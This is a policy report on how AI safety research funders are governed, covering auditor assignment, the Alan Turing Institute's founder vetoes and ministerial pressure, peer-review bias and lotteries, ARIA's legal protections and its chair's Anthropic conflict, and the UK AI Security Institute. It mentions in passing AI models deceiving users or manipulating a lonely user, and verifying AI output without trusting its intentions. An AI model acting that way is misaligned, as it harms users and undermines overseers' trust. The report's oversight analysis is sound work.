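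Assigning auditors is the strongest part of the plan, and good evidence supports it. The Indian state of Gujarat required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three other economists, describes a trial of an alternative. Auditors were randomly assigned to factories, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that others might repeat their measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the trial were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so assignment alone may not explain all of the improvement.

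The fee is the weakest part because it is voluntary. Companies that expect a bad audit have the most reason to stay out, which is the adverse selection that insurers face. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids this by charging reactor owners compulsory fees, which cover most of its budget, including research. The carmakers joined the Health Effects Institute (HEI) voluntarily, but they had a legal duty to produce health research either way. A law could give AI companies a similar reason to join a clearinghouse by requiring audits and letting them choose between the clearinghouse and a more burdensome government inspection.

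In response to *Slaughter*, the federation proposes leaving the technical work to private auditors and having a federal clearinghouse oversee them. The president could not dismiss the auditors directly. But the clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, and a president who could dismiss its head could influence both decisions. HEI avoids this problem because no part of the government runs it.

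### Where the car comparison breaks down

HEI studies things that scientists can measure with standard instruments. A researcher can measure fine particles in micrograms per cubic metre by drawing air through a filter and weighing it, and a rival can repeat the measurement. Deaths are even easier to count. The Gujarat trial worked partly because someone could go back to the same chimney and check. AI researchers, by contrast, have no agreed unit for a model's tendency to deceive its users, and a small change in the wording of a test can change the result. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

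Slow research and review would also be a problem for AI safety. The Harvard study followed its participants for more than 14 years, and HEI published its reanalysis three years after EPA set the standards. These delays were acceptable because people would still be breathing fine particles in 2000. But a company could replace an AI model several times before a study on HEI's timetable reached the Review Committee. A faster body might publish researchers' results first and the committee's commentary a few weeks later, although the public would then see some of the errors that the committee now catches.

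HEI's researchers also seldom needed anything from the companies except money, since anyone can buy a car or put an air sampler on a school roof. An AI safety researcher can test a chatbot that is on sale, or study a model whose weights the developer has published. But the most useful time to find a dangerous ability is before release, when only the developer has the model, and researchers always need the developer's consent to work on a closed model's weights. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that leading companies have now committed to giving outside evaluators access, but that it is still unclear whether the results will be useful. A company can also withdraw a voluntary commitment.

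Nuclear power is the better comparison on access. A nuclear regulator can demand a manufacturer's test data because it can refuse a licence, and it can commission its own experiments when it doubts the data. An AI safety funder without such powers would have to write access into the terms on which companies contribute. Each contributor could agree in advance to provide its models to any team the selection committee chose, with no right to refuse a particular researcher or approve the findings. A short delay before publication to let the company fix a security hole would be reasonable if someone else set its length.

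AI researchers could copy HEI's reanalysis sooner, because it would need no new measuring instrument or licensing power. Like Harvard, AI companies keep the records behind their safety results private, sometimes for good reasons such as security. A team that the company did not choose could examine the records in confidence, rerun the analysis and publish its conclusions without releasing the records. The company would have to agree to this, and Harvard agreed when Congress and industry were already demanding the files.

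## The Alan Turing Institute and capture by established universities

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) stays credible by balancing two funders. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, also began with several funders, but its founding universities kept a veto over its decisions after they stopped paying its core costs. By then the government was its main funder, and in 2025 a minister used that position to change what the institute worked on.

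### A charity with founders' vetoes

George Osborne, then chancellor, announced £42 million for a data science institute in his March 2014 budget. A year later, five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London) signed a joint-venture agreement with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Computer Weekly reported that each university was putting up £5 million and that the Lloyd's Register Foundation, an engineering safety charity, had offered £10 million for research. The government was therefore providing a little over half of the initial £77 million.

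The institute opened in 2015 at the British Library in London as a company with charitable status, so its trustees rather than ministers were legally responsible for it. The founders had their own people on the board. The University of Cambridge described the mathematician John Aston as its "representative", and Oxford Mathematics called Peter Grindrod its "nominee". Charity law requires trustees to act for the charity and not for whoever nominated them, but a professor may find it hard to separate the charity's interests from those of the university that employs them.

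The Turing's joint-venture agreement involved the board in operational decisions and gave every member a veto. Any one founder could stop almost anything, including a reform that would have reduced the founders' influence. HEI's sponsors, by contrast, can each block a new director but not a study. The Turing's veto remained after Leeds, Manchester, Newcastle and Queen Mary University of London joined as partners.

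### What the critics said and what reviewers found

The government added AI to the institute's remit in 2017. That year, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Critics say the institute missed the transformer's importance. Martin Goodson, then of the Royal Statistical Society, called the institute "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK", according to *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), a critical essay. In June 2023 the former party leaders Tony Blair and William Hague wrote that the institute had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge" and recommended winding it down, according to Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory*.

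Capture may have contributed to this. A board drawn from established departments is likely to back what those departments already do well, and in 2015 few British departments worked on large neural networks. But the Tony Blair Institute also complained that the AI strategies of Cambridge and the government barely mentioned language models. Nobody has shown that a different board with the same budget would have recognised the importance of these models sooner.

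The charge that the institute served its members has better support. EPSRC commissioned its *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) from a panel led by Nick Jennings, the vice-chancellor of Loughborough, which was not a founding university. The panel praised the research, including an AI system that could control a section of airspace in live trials, but was much harsher about governance. It found that the vetoes had slowed decisions and that the board risked over-representing the founding universities, which was "hard to justify" because they no longer provided core funding. The institute's outside partnerships seemed to depend on local and established links. Some academics elsewhere saw it as a rival for grants rather than a national body working on their behalf.

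The panel did not find that the founders had steered money to themselves, but it would have struggled to tell, because it could not easily work out how the institute had spent its core grant. Separate auditors could not rely on the staff costs charged to some projects, because staff had not filled in timesheets consistently. So the review showed that the structure favoured insiders, but not how much they gained from it.

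EPSRC shared the blame. It had recently been giving the institute its core funding one year at a time, which the panel said prevented long-term planning. It also held several roles that would have been better kept separate. It was a partner in the joint venture, had an official on the board, paid the core grant and commissioned the review. Kedar Pandya, the EPSRC director responsible for acting on the panel's advice, also sat on the panel as its adviser.

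The panel recommended at least £15 million a year in core funding for five more years, conditional on a new governance structure, a clearer strategy, a plan for carrying it out and a five-year financial plan. It also warned UKRI not to reuse the founding model, for this institute or any other, without understanding the consequences. In March 2024 the chief executive, Jean Innes, welcomed the findings and said the institute had already updated and streamlined its constitutional documents. The institute was therefore dealing with its founders' control more than a year before a minister intervened.

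### Peter Kyle's letter

In 2024 the government awarded the institute £100 million over five years. According to UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the money was for work on health, the environment, and defence and national security. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, and asked for a narrower focus.

Holyrood's *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* quotes much of the letter. Kyle acknowledged that the institute was independent but pointed to its "current reliance on public funding". He wanted defence and national security at its core, and an executive team with "a relevant background and sector knowledge" to lead the change. He wrote that the institute should keep its money for now, but that the government might review its longer-term funding as early as the following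 year.

Like Michelle Donelan's letter to UKRI and Jason Clare's to the Australian Research Council, this one had no legal force. The board could have refused, but in practice it had little choice. The core grant pays for rent, computers, lawyers, personnel staff and executives, and Jennings's panel thought other funders were unlikely to cover such costs. Even if the institute had won every project grant it applied for, it might still have been unable to keep its offices open. A funder's power therefore depends on which costs it covers as well as on its share of total funding.

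On 15 August Innes and Gurr agreed to "step up" work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). Three weeks later Innes announced that she was leaving, saying it was the "right time for new leadership" (Times Higher Education, *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down*, 2025).

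Kyle had a reasonable case. Taxpayers were the main funders, official reviewers had found serious faults, and defence was already one of the institute's three priorities. Even strong supporters of the Haldane principle mostly leave broad decisions, such as choosing between defence and health research, to ministers. But Kyle went beyond choosing a theme when he asked for new leaders, and he reopened a five-year settlement in its second year. Arm's-length bodies are supposed to prevent this time inconsistency. A researcher who had joined in 2024 to work on climate models would have had good reason to feel misled.

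The letter did not start the cuts, although some reports suggest that it did. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* links it to the loss of 78 projects. But according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*, chief scientist Mark Girolami had said in April, three months before the letter, that the institute would continue only 22 of its 104 projects. The BBC also reports that at the end of 2024, 93 staff had signed a letter expressing no confidence in the leadership. The minister probably had more influence over which work survived. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* reports that after Innes resigned, managers allegedly told staff that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. Research on how AI harms people would often fall under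 those headings.

### The staff complaint

In August 2025 staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, about the institute's governance and internal culture (Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025)). They accused its leaders of misusing public funds and warned that the institute might collapse if Kyle withdrew its money. Gurr told the BBC that there was "no substance" to the allegations and that an outside party had investigated them, according to HR Grapevine's *‘No substance’* (2025). An article in UnHerd (2025) attributed the complaint to staff aggrieved at losing their projects, though that motive would have no bearing on whether the allegations were true.

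An earlier complaint had gone to UKRI, which passed it to the institute's own whistleblowing team. UKRI said it had not investigated directly because the institute is a separate organisation, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure*. The institute said an independent investigation had found no concerns. When a member of the House of Lords asked about the restructuring, the minister Patrick Vallance gave a similar answer. He replied in September that the Turing was "an independent organisation" and was handling the matter internally, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). So the government had a large say in the institute's strategy and leadership but did not have to answer for the redundancies.

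### The position in late 2026

UKRI published another review of the institute in April 2026. *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports that the reviewers saw clear evidence of scientific excellence but thought strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". They recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, within a year of Kyle requesting a defence focus. They also wanted the institute to reinstate external scientific advice. Its absence is worrying because outside scientists are among the few people who could have objected to both the founders' habits and a minister's priorities.

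The new chief executive, George Williamson, previously ran the government unit that builds devices for the spy agencies. Stan (2026), in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*, reports that Williamson wants national resilience to be the main focus and hopes to build small, nationally owned AI models. By late October the institute was advertising for a scientist to lead work on "sovereign language modelling". Williamson also said he had seen no convincing evidence for the probabilities that some people in the industry give for AI wiping out humanity. Many researchers would agree, but staff who want to study how people might lose control of an AI system now work under a chief executive who doubts the most serious version of the problem, in an institute with a single mission.

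On 30 November a further review found "positive progress" on value for money (Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026)). The institute has survived and may well do useful defence work.

The institute's earlier troubles probably made the minister's intervention easier. If academics across Britain had regarded the institute as their own, it would have had more defenders in 2025. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, welcomed Kyle's letter and called for every trustee to be replaced, with priority for leaders from AI, defence and start-ups (UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up, says think tank* (2025)). Such trustees would bring useful knowledge, but some would also have an interest in what the institute bought and built. In his slides *Ten years of Turing* (2025), Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist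 who worked at the institute, called the original set-up "daft" because it was both exclusive and fragmented. He also complained of "noisy side channels from government undermining research independence".

### Favouritism among reviewers

A legal agreement set out the founding universities' power, so a review panel could find it. Insiders can also favour each other through peer review, which is much harder to detect because funders rarely release reviewers' scores.

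In 1995 the Swedish Medical Research Council had 114 applicants, 62 men and 52 women, for 20 postdoctoral fellowships. Men won 16 of them. Five reviewers scored each applicant from 0 to 4 on scientific competence, the research proposal and its methods. The council multiplied each reviewer's three scores together and averaged the five results. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold, two medical researchers at Gothenburg University, had to go to court to get the scores. They published their analysis in 1997 as *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*.

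Wennerås and Wold measured each applicant's output by counting papers and weighting them by how often other researchers cited the journals that published them. They then estimated what else affected the competence score. A woman needed about 64 more of these "impact points" than a man to get the same score, or roughly three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*. A tie to a committee member, such as having been their student, was worth about 67 points.

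The tie added about 0.22 to the competence score. For an applicant who scored 3 on everything, that would raise the total from 27 to about 29. With nearly six applicants for each place, that difference could easily decide who won.

The council already had a recusal rule, so reviewers with ties to an applicant did not score that applicant. Their colleagues on the committee, who had to work with them, gave the higher scores anyway.

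This was one funding round in one country, and journal citations are a crude measure of competence. Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the analysis on later Swedish medical applications in *Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (2008). The bias against women had gone, and women now received scores about 10% higher than comparable men. But applicants with ties to a reviewer still had an advantage of about 15%.

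*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), by Kevin Boudreau and three colleagues, describes an experiment that tested for a different bias. The team collected 150 research proposals at a leading American medical school and recruited 142 researchers to judge them. Each researcher scored 15 randomly chosen proposals, which gave 2,130 scores, and neither side knew the other's identity. The team measured each proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of its standard medical index terms had never appeared together in earlier papers.

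Highly novel proposals got lower scores. Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws. The expertise result is more secure because the team assigned proposals to reviewers at random, whereas the novel proposals may have been weaker in ways the team could not measure. The experiment did not show which ideas would have worked.

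The two sets of findings are compatible, because reviewers may be hard on their own field in general but generous to people they or their colleagues know. Reviewers have less opportunity to favour those people when proposals are anonymous, as in Boudreau's experiment.

Both biases would probably be worse in AI safety. Many senior researchers in this small field have taught, hired or written papers with one another, so most applicants might have ties to at least one committee member. A newcomer from, say, aviation safety would start at a disadvantage that no recusal rule would remove. The field is also too young to have settled methods, so a penalty for novelty would fall on a large share of its proposals. And if reviewers are hardest on the approach they know best, the agency's choice of reviewers would affect which approaches it funded, even if every reviewer were honest.

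### Outside reviewers and lotteries

Some funders look for reviewers with fewer ties to applicants. The Austrian Science Fund, for example, sends applications only to experts abroad, because in a small country most specialists know each other. This would help less in AI safety, where researchers from different countries meet at the same conferences. A funder could instead add reviewers from neighbouring subjects such as computer security or statistics.

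But outsiders know less. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li studied grant decisions at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. She found that reviewers were more biased about work in their own area but also better at judging its quality. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so replacing all the insiders could make decisions worse. For an AI safety funder, a mixed panel is probably better than one made up only of outsiders.

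A partial lottery also reduces the damage from bias. Suppose 60 teams apply for 12 grants, and reviewers agree that five proposals are outstanding and 30 are too weak to fund. The funder then draws seven of the remaining 25 at random instead of debating their merits. A friend on the committee can still help a proposal into the draw, but can no longer win it a grant by moving it from fifteenth place to tenth.

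The case for a lottery among the middle group of proposals depends on whether reviewers can rank them reliably. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 cancer research applications and found essentially no agreement between reviewers of the same application. NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the experiment does not show that reviewers fail to spot bad proposals, but it suggests that they cannot rank good ones consistently.

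Several funders have used lotteries to award research grants. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done so since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, small awards for unconventional ideas. Proposals enter the draw if a panel finds that they meet the criteria. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu et al., 2020) reports a survey of applicants in which 63% of the 126 who replied accepted the method for these grants and 25% opposed it. Opinion was almost evenly split on using it for other grants. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, let a jury choose some projects and drew others by lot. In 2022, the British Academy began awarding its small research grants by lottery among all the applications that met its quality standard.

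These experiments mostly show that lotteries are workable and that many applicants tolerate them. There is much less evidence on whether they improve research. Lotteries also suit small grants better than large ones, and an AI safety funder should not use one to decide whether to fund a £10 million laboratory or a project that involves dangerous biological knowledge. Ministers may find a lottery embarrassing to defend in parliament, but a minister or an AI company would struggle to accuse officials of targeting them with a grant awarded at random.

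A funder can also let one expert choose the projects instead of a panel. This risks favouritism, but the funder can decide faster and back stranger ideas. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) lets its programme directors choose projects this way.

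## ARIA, its legal protections and its chair

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds speculative research, in fields from neurotechnology to climate science, that most funders would think too likely to fail. The British government modelled it on DARPA, the American defence agency behind the early internet, and wanted it to be independent of ministers and free of the research councils' procedures. Parliament gave ARIA stronger legal protection than UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) has, but gave ministers much more power over its chair than over its executives. In September 2026 the chair, Matt Clifford, announced that he was joining Anthropic, a frontier AI company, and resigned as chair within days.

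### What the Act stops ministers doing

Under the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, a minister can direct ARIA's work only when the minister considers it "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security". UKRI has no such protection, since ministers can direct how it spends its grants. But ARIA's exception is still wide, because "expedient" is a low bar. The Act also does not require the minister to publish a direction or tell parliament about it, whereas Australia's Act requires a short statement when a minister blocks a grant on security grounds.

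ARIA also has unusual protection from closure. The Act lets a minister dissolve it by regulations, which is quicker than passing a new law, but not until ten years after Royal Assent, which the *Explanatory Notes* to the Act date to 24 February 2022. From 2032 a minister would have to consult ARIA and then win a vote in both houses. Parliament could still close it sooner by repealing the Act, but would have to do so publicly. So far ARIA has outlasted the government that created it and two of its sponsor departments.

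The Act does much less to protect ARIA's money. Under it, the minister "may make grants", with no minimum, and may attach conditions to them. The Act also has no equivalent of UKRI's Haldane duty. The government promised at least £800 million over the parliament, according to the recruitment firm Saxton Bampfylde's notice for the first chair. That is about a fiftieth of what UKRI has for the four years from April 2026. The minister cannot close ARIA before 2032 but could leave it with an office and no programmes, or make next year's grant conditional on work for the defence industry. A court might object to a condition that amounted to a direction, but the Act does not specify when a condition becomes one.

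The rules differ sharply for the two groups on ARIA's board. Executive members run the agency, while non-executive members, who must be the majority, oversee it part-time.

| Minister's power | Chair and other non-executives | Chief executive and other executives |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Minister appoints | Chair appoints; minister can refuse only on national security grounds |
| Pay | Minister decides | Chair decides, with the minister's consent |
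| Dismissal | Any grounds the minister considers appropriate | National security grounds only |

The two exceptions are the first chief executive, whom the minister appointed, and the government's chief scientific adviser, who sits on the board automatically. A chief executive can serve at most two terms of up to five years each.

A minister who dislikes ARIA's choices cannot sack the chief executive who makes them, so the chief executive is better protected than the head of the US National Science Foundation. But the minister can replace the chair, who appoints the executives. A minister willing to wait for the chief executive's term to end could therefore change the agency's leadership without using a national security power.

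### Freedom from information requests

Britain's Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request information held by the public bodies it lists. Parliament left ARIA off the list. The government argued that answering requests would burden a small agency that was meant to move fast, and that people could still put questions to its sponsor department, which the law covers. Parliament also exempted ARIA's research spending from the public procurement rules then in force.

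Liberal Democrat and Labour peers objected when the bill reached the House of Lords in late 2021, but ministers did not give way. The peers thought that a body with £800 million of public money and few other constraints needed more openness, and pointed out that DARPA has to answer freedom of information requests under American law.

The peers who opposed ARIA's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act had the better argument. Under the Act, a body outside central government can refuse any request that would cost more than £450 to answer, equivalent to 18 hours' work under the rules, so no single request could tie up the staff for long. The Act also has exemptions for national security, commercial interests and research awaiting publication. These would cover most of what an AI safety funder should keep secret, such as a method for making a model help with a cyberattack. A complete exemption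 therefore mainly protects ordinary information, such as why the agency preferred one team to another or which board members recused themselves.

ARIA must give the minister any information they request in connection with their functions, even if it had promised someone confidentiality, with exceptions for personal data and legal advice. The minister can therefore learn much that journalists and rejected applicants cannot.

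ARIA answers for its spending in other ways. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, examines its accounts, and the minister must lay these and an annual report before parliament. The parliamentary ombudsman can investigate complaints about it. MPs can question its leaders, though the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee elected after the 2024 election first did so on 3 September 2025, according to the transcript of *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025).

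### One director, one programme

ARIA hires scientists and engineers as programme directors for a few years. A director drafts a thesis about a neglected problem, publishes it for comment and, if ARIA's leaders approve, gets a budget of around £50 million. The director then writes the call for proposals, chooses the projects and can later enlarge, redirect or stop them. Outside experts may advise, but no panel ranks the proposals and the director does not have to follow the majority of them. The Act encourages this by letting ARIA give particular weight to research that "carries a high risk of failure".

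Researchers know which director to blame for a bad choice, but that director's blind spots and friendships affect the whole programme. Outsiders would usually check for favouritism by comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants, but ARIA's freedom of information exemption makes that difficult.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's best-known work on AI safety is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that programme director David Dalrymple launched in 2024. It aims to let people use powerful AI where mistakes are dangerous, without having to trust it.

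Suppose an electricity network wants an AI system to balance supply and demand. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the network and a specification of what must not happen, such as a blackout in a hospital district. The AI then proposes a way of running the network, with a proof that, in the model, the chance of breaking the specification is below a set limit. A separate program, simple enough for people to check by hand, verifies the proof. If the proof fails, the network keeps its old controls. The engineers do not need to know how the AI reached its answer or whether its intentions were good.

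The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If engineers leave out of it the possibility that a heatwave could shut several power stations at once, even a correct proof will not prevent the blackout. The method also suits electricity networks better than chatbots, because nobody knows how to specify mathematically that a chatbot must not, for example, manipulate a lonely user.

The programme needed AI systems that could help write such models and proofs. ARIA planned to give about £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to build them. Several teams would first get small grants to develop full proposals, and ARIA would then choose one. Because the winner might produce a powerful AI system, ARIA made governance and security part of the competition alongside science. Applicants had to explain how the organisation would make decisions about research, release and use in the public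 interest, how it would withstand commercial pressure, and how it would protect its models from theft.

ARIA dropped the second stage before choosing a winner because frontier companies' general-purpose models were improving so quickly that a specialised system costing £18 million looked likely to fall behind. It focused instead on the mathematical tools that any capable model could use.

The change was probably a sensible use of public money, and a research council with a committee behind each programme might well have taken longer to make it. But teams had worked on proposals for an organisation that will not exist, and the programme came to rely more on models that private companies control. Researchers also lost a rare chance to see whether a public funder can get a grantee to accept strict governance rules in exchange for money. The Act that protects ARIA when a minister has a change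 of mind does not protect grantees when ARIA changes its plans.

### The chair's new job

Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, became ARIA's first chair in July 2022. In January 2025 he also became the prime minister's unpaid adviser on AI opportunities, reporting directly to the prime minister and to the minister in charge of ARIA's sponsor department. That month Clark (2025), a junior minister, told parliament in the written answer *Matt Clifford* that Clifford had declared his outside interests and agreed mitigations with the department's most senior official, and that the government had published them. As an adviser, ARIA's chair was therefore working for the minister who was supposed to stay at arm's length from ARIA. Clifford left the advisory role later that year.

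The conflict of interest that ended Clifford's time as chair began in the summer of 2026. McDonald (2026), the science minister, wrote to the Commons science committee that officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. They assessed whether he could stay on as chair, considering both actual and perceived conflicts. In August they agreed with the interim permanent secretary, the department's top official, that Clifford would stand aside from decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic and would not let the company use what he learned at ARIA.

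Clifford announced his job at Anthropic on 2 September. He was to be managing director for international affairs, leading the company's work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. The post was full-time, as Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* noted, but he planned to keep the ARIA chair.

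On 4 September Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she said that ARIA's chair staying in post created "a clear conflict of interest", as the body's research was largely "AI-related or AI-enabled". She asked what assessment officials had made of the conflict, and whether the government would ever consider a conflict too big for recusal to resolve.

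Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day, saying he did not want the new role to distract from ARIA's work. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reported that the business and science secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a replacement. Clifford presented the decision as his own, while the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* said that the same facts fit both accounts and that nobody had alleged impropriety.

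For the two months in between, the department agreed a further set of rules, which McDonald set out on 18 September:

1. Clifford should stand aside from discussions and decisions, including on funding, that could influence the wider AI sector in ways that disproportionately benefit Anthropic, even indirectly.
2. He should not let Anthropic gain from information he obtained as chair, and sensitive government information must stay confidential. ARIA, for its part, should not share sensitive information about the AI sector or Anthropic inappropriately.
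3. ARIA should agree no partnerships with Anthropic during the period, and Clifford should take no part in any papers, discussions or decisions about possible ones.
4. He should not use the chair, or appear to use it, to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
5. He should consider whether Anthropic's public positions could seem to conflict with his duties as chair, and raise any concerns early.

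ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on any use of these rules, and its chief executive had to brief the whole board on them.

*UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Anthropic had said from the start that the role would not conflict with Clifford's work at ARIA. According to The Next Web, the company gave more detail to Sifted, a news site about start-ups. ARIA holds a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it does with other AI providers. Anthropic said that Clifford was not involved in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and could not see them. ARIA's executives handled them with outside lawyers, behind an "ethical wall", a barrier that keeps information from particular people.

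### What recusal can do

The licence was the easier half of the problem because it involved one contract with one supplier, and other people could negotiate it. Recusal works well where a conflict is narrow and everyone can see when it arises.

A body like ARIA could hardly manage without recusal. The UK government's *Non-Executive Directors, Advanced Research Invention Agency*, a notice of two vacancies, offered £15,000 a year for six days' work. Anyone who takes such a post is likely to have another job, and a technology expert's other job may well be in the industry. ARIA's *Our team* page lists a non-executive, Max Jaderberg, who is president of Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. ARIA's advisers include Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. If ARIA is choosing between two AI models for its laboratories, Jaderberg can leave the room and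 the rest of the board can decide.

The rest of ARIA's portfolio was a harder problem, because an AI company has an interest in far more than the contracts that name it. Before Clifford's move, for example, ARIA decided to drop the £18 million organisation and rely on general-purpose models. That choice could benefit a developer of such models, like Anthropic, even if nobody mentioned the company. Under McDonald's first rule, a chair who worked for Anthropic would probably have had to stand aside from the decision. He would have faced the same question over a programme on cheaper AI chips, on tests that expose unsafe models, or on an approach to AI that might replace large language models. If he stood aside every time, ARIA would have no chair for much of its most important work, but a rule that applied only when Anthropic was named would miss most of the conflict.

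The word "disproportionate" made that judgement even harder. A programme that benefits every frontier company equally would seem to fall outside the rule, even though it would benefit the chair's employer.

A chair also influences decisions without voting on them. ARIA's chair appoints the executives, helps to set their pay and shapes what the board discusses. Staff who know where the chair works may hesitate to propose something that would annoy that company, even if the chair would not have objected. The chair's influence also weakens the reporting arrangement, because the department relied on ARIA to report on its own chair, and on a chief executive to brief colleagues about someone who appoints executives and helps to set their pay. The arrangement covered only two months, and a departing chair had little power over anyone's career, but it would have been a poor arrangement for a full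 term.

Recusal does not erase what a chair has learned about which research teams are struggling, what ministers plan to spend and which technologies look promising. The information rules forbade Clifford to let Anthropic benefit from this knowledge, but he could hardly keep it from influencing his judgement in a job dealing with governments. That job covered the British government, so he could expect to meet the same ministers for both employers. Leaving ARIA ends this overlap, but he still has the knowledge. *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI Strategy* (Darling, 2026), published in openDemocracy, argued that British start-ups would now be competing with the "best-connected AI lobbyist" in the country, who was meant to be their champion.

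McDonald's third rule suggests that the department saw the limits of recusal. It stopped ARIA from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic, whoever made the decision. This protected the agency's reputation, but it meant that the chair's conflict also limited researchers who might have wanted such a partnership. That hardly mattered for two months, but over a four-year term it could have kept an AI safety funder from working with one of the few companies whose models it most needed to study.

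Officials had a reasonable case for trying to keep Clifford as chair. People who understand advanced AI and can run a public board are rare, Clifford had declared the job before he took it, and ARIA had just changed its chief executive. *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA* (Lewin, 2025) reports that Kathleen Fisher, a former DARPA director, was due to join in February 2026. Losing the founding chair a few months later was a real setback. But the officials had set out to judge perceived conflicts as well as actual ones, and they misjudged how this one would look to parliament. They had about a month to design the arrangement, which ended four days after it became public.

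Publishing the assessment in August might have exposed the problem before Clifford started the job. The government had published the measures for managing his conflicts of interest as an adviser in 2025, but MPs got an outline of the new ones only after he had resigned. A clear rule would be better still, and the Act lets the minister make regulations on how ARIA's members deal with conflicts. The rule could bar a chair from taking paid work with any company that stands to gain from a large part of the portfolio, while letting ordinary members keep outside jobs and stand aside when necessary. People with industry experience could still become chair if they left the company first.

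Britain already reviews some moves from government to industry. *Advice Letter Liam Booth Smith External Affairs Anthropic*, from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), considered the risks when a former Downing Street adviser wanted to join the same company. ACOBA noted that the government had signed an agreement with Anthropic in February 2025 to explore uses of AI in public services, and that the adviser's office would have had oversight of AI policy across the public sector. Clifford's case was harder because he intended to hold both jobs at once, while this kind of advice deals with people who have left government.

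In his letter, McDonald did not say when, if ever, a conflict would be too large for recusal to resolve. He called the transition rules a "comprehensive framework" and said he had asked officials to consider how the new department could strengthen its procedures.

### Finding a successor

McDonald wrote that the department would begin arranging to appoint a new chair during the transition. At the start of December, more than three weeks after Clifford was due to leave, ARIA's page did not show a chair. It listed the number of non-executives on the board as seven but named only six.

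ARIA can carry on in the meantime, because under the Act a vacancy does not invalidate the board's decisions. Its programme directors can continue to choose projects. But only the chair can appoint executives, so ARIA might struggle to replace one who left before the minister appointed a new chair. The minister also has wide discretion in choosing the next chair, because the Act does not require the chair to have scientific experience or to be independent of the companies that might gain from ARIA's work.

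## The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the British government and funds research on making them safe, has no equivalent of the Act of Parliament that limits ministers' control over ARIA's chief executive. It is a unit of a ministry, its staff are civil servants, and ministers can change its remit or move it to another department by announcement. They changed its name and remit in February 2025 and moved it in July 2026.

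### Why it began inside a ministry

The main attraction of setting up AISI inside a ministry was speed, because a unit there needs neither a bill nor an exception to the Cabinet Office's last-resort rule for new public bodies. Rishi Sunak's government set aside £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023 and turned the taskforce into AISI that November, in time for the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. ARIA took much longer. The government promised money for it in March 2020, and the Act that created it passed nearly two years later.

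Ministries usually pay too little to attract AI researchers. AISI adds an allowance for technical staff to the normal civil service salary, and has advertised posts at up to about £145,000. Companies pay much more, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI has still been good at attracting top technical people into government (*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Some came from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

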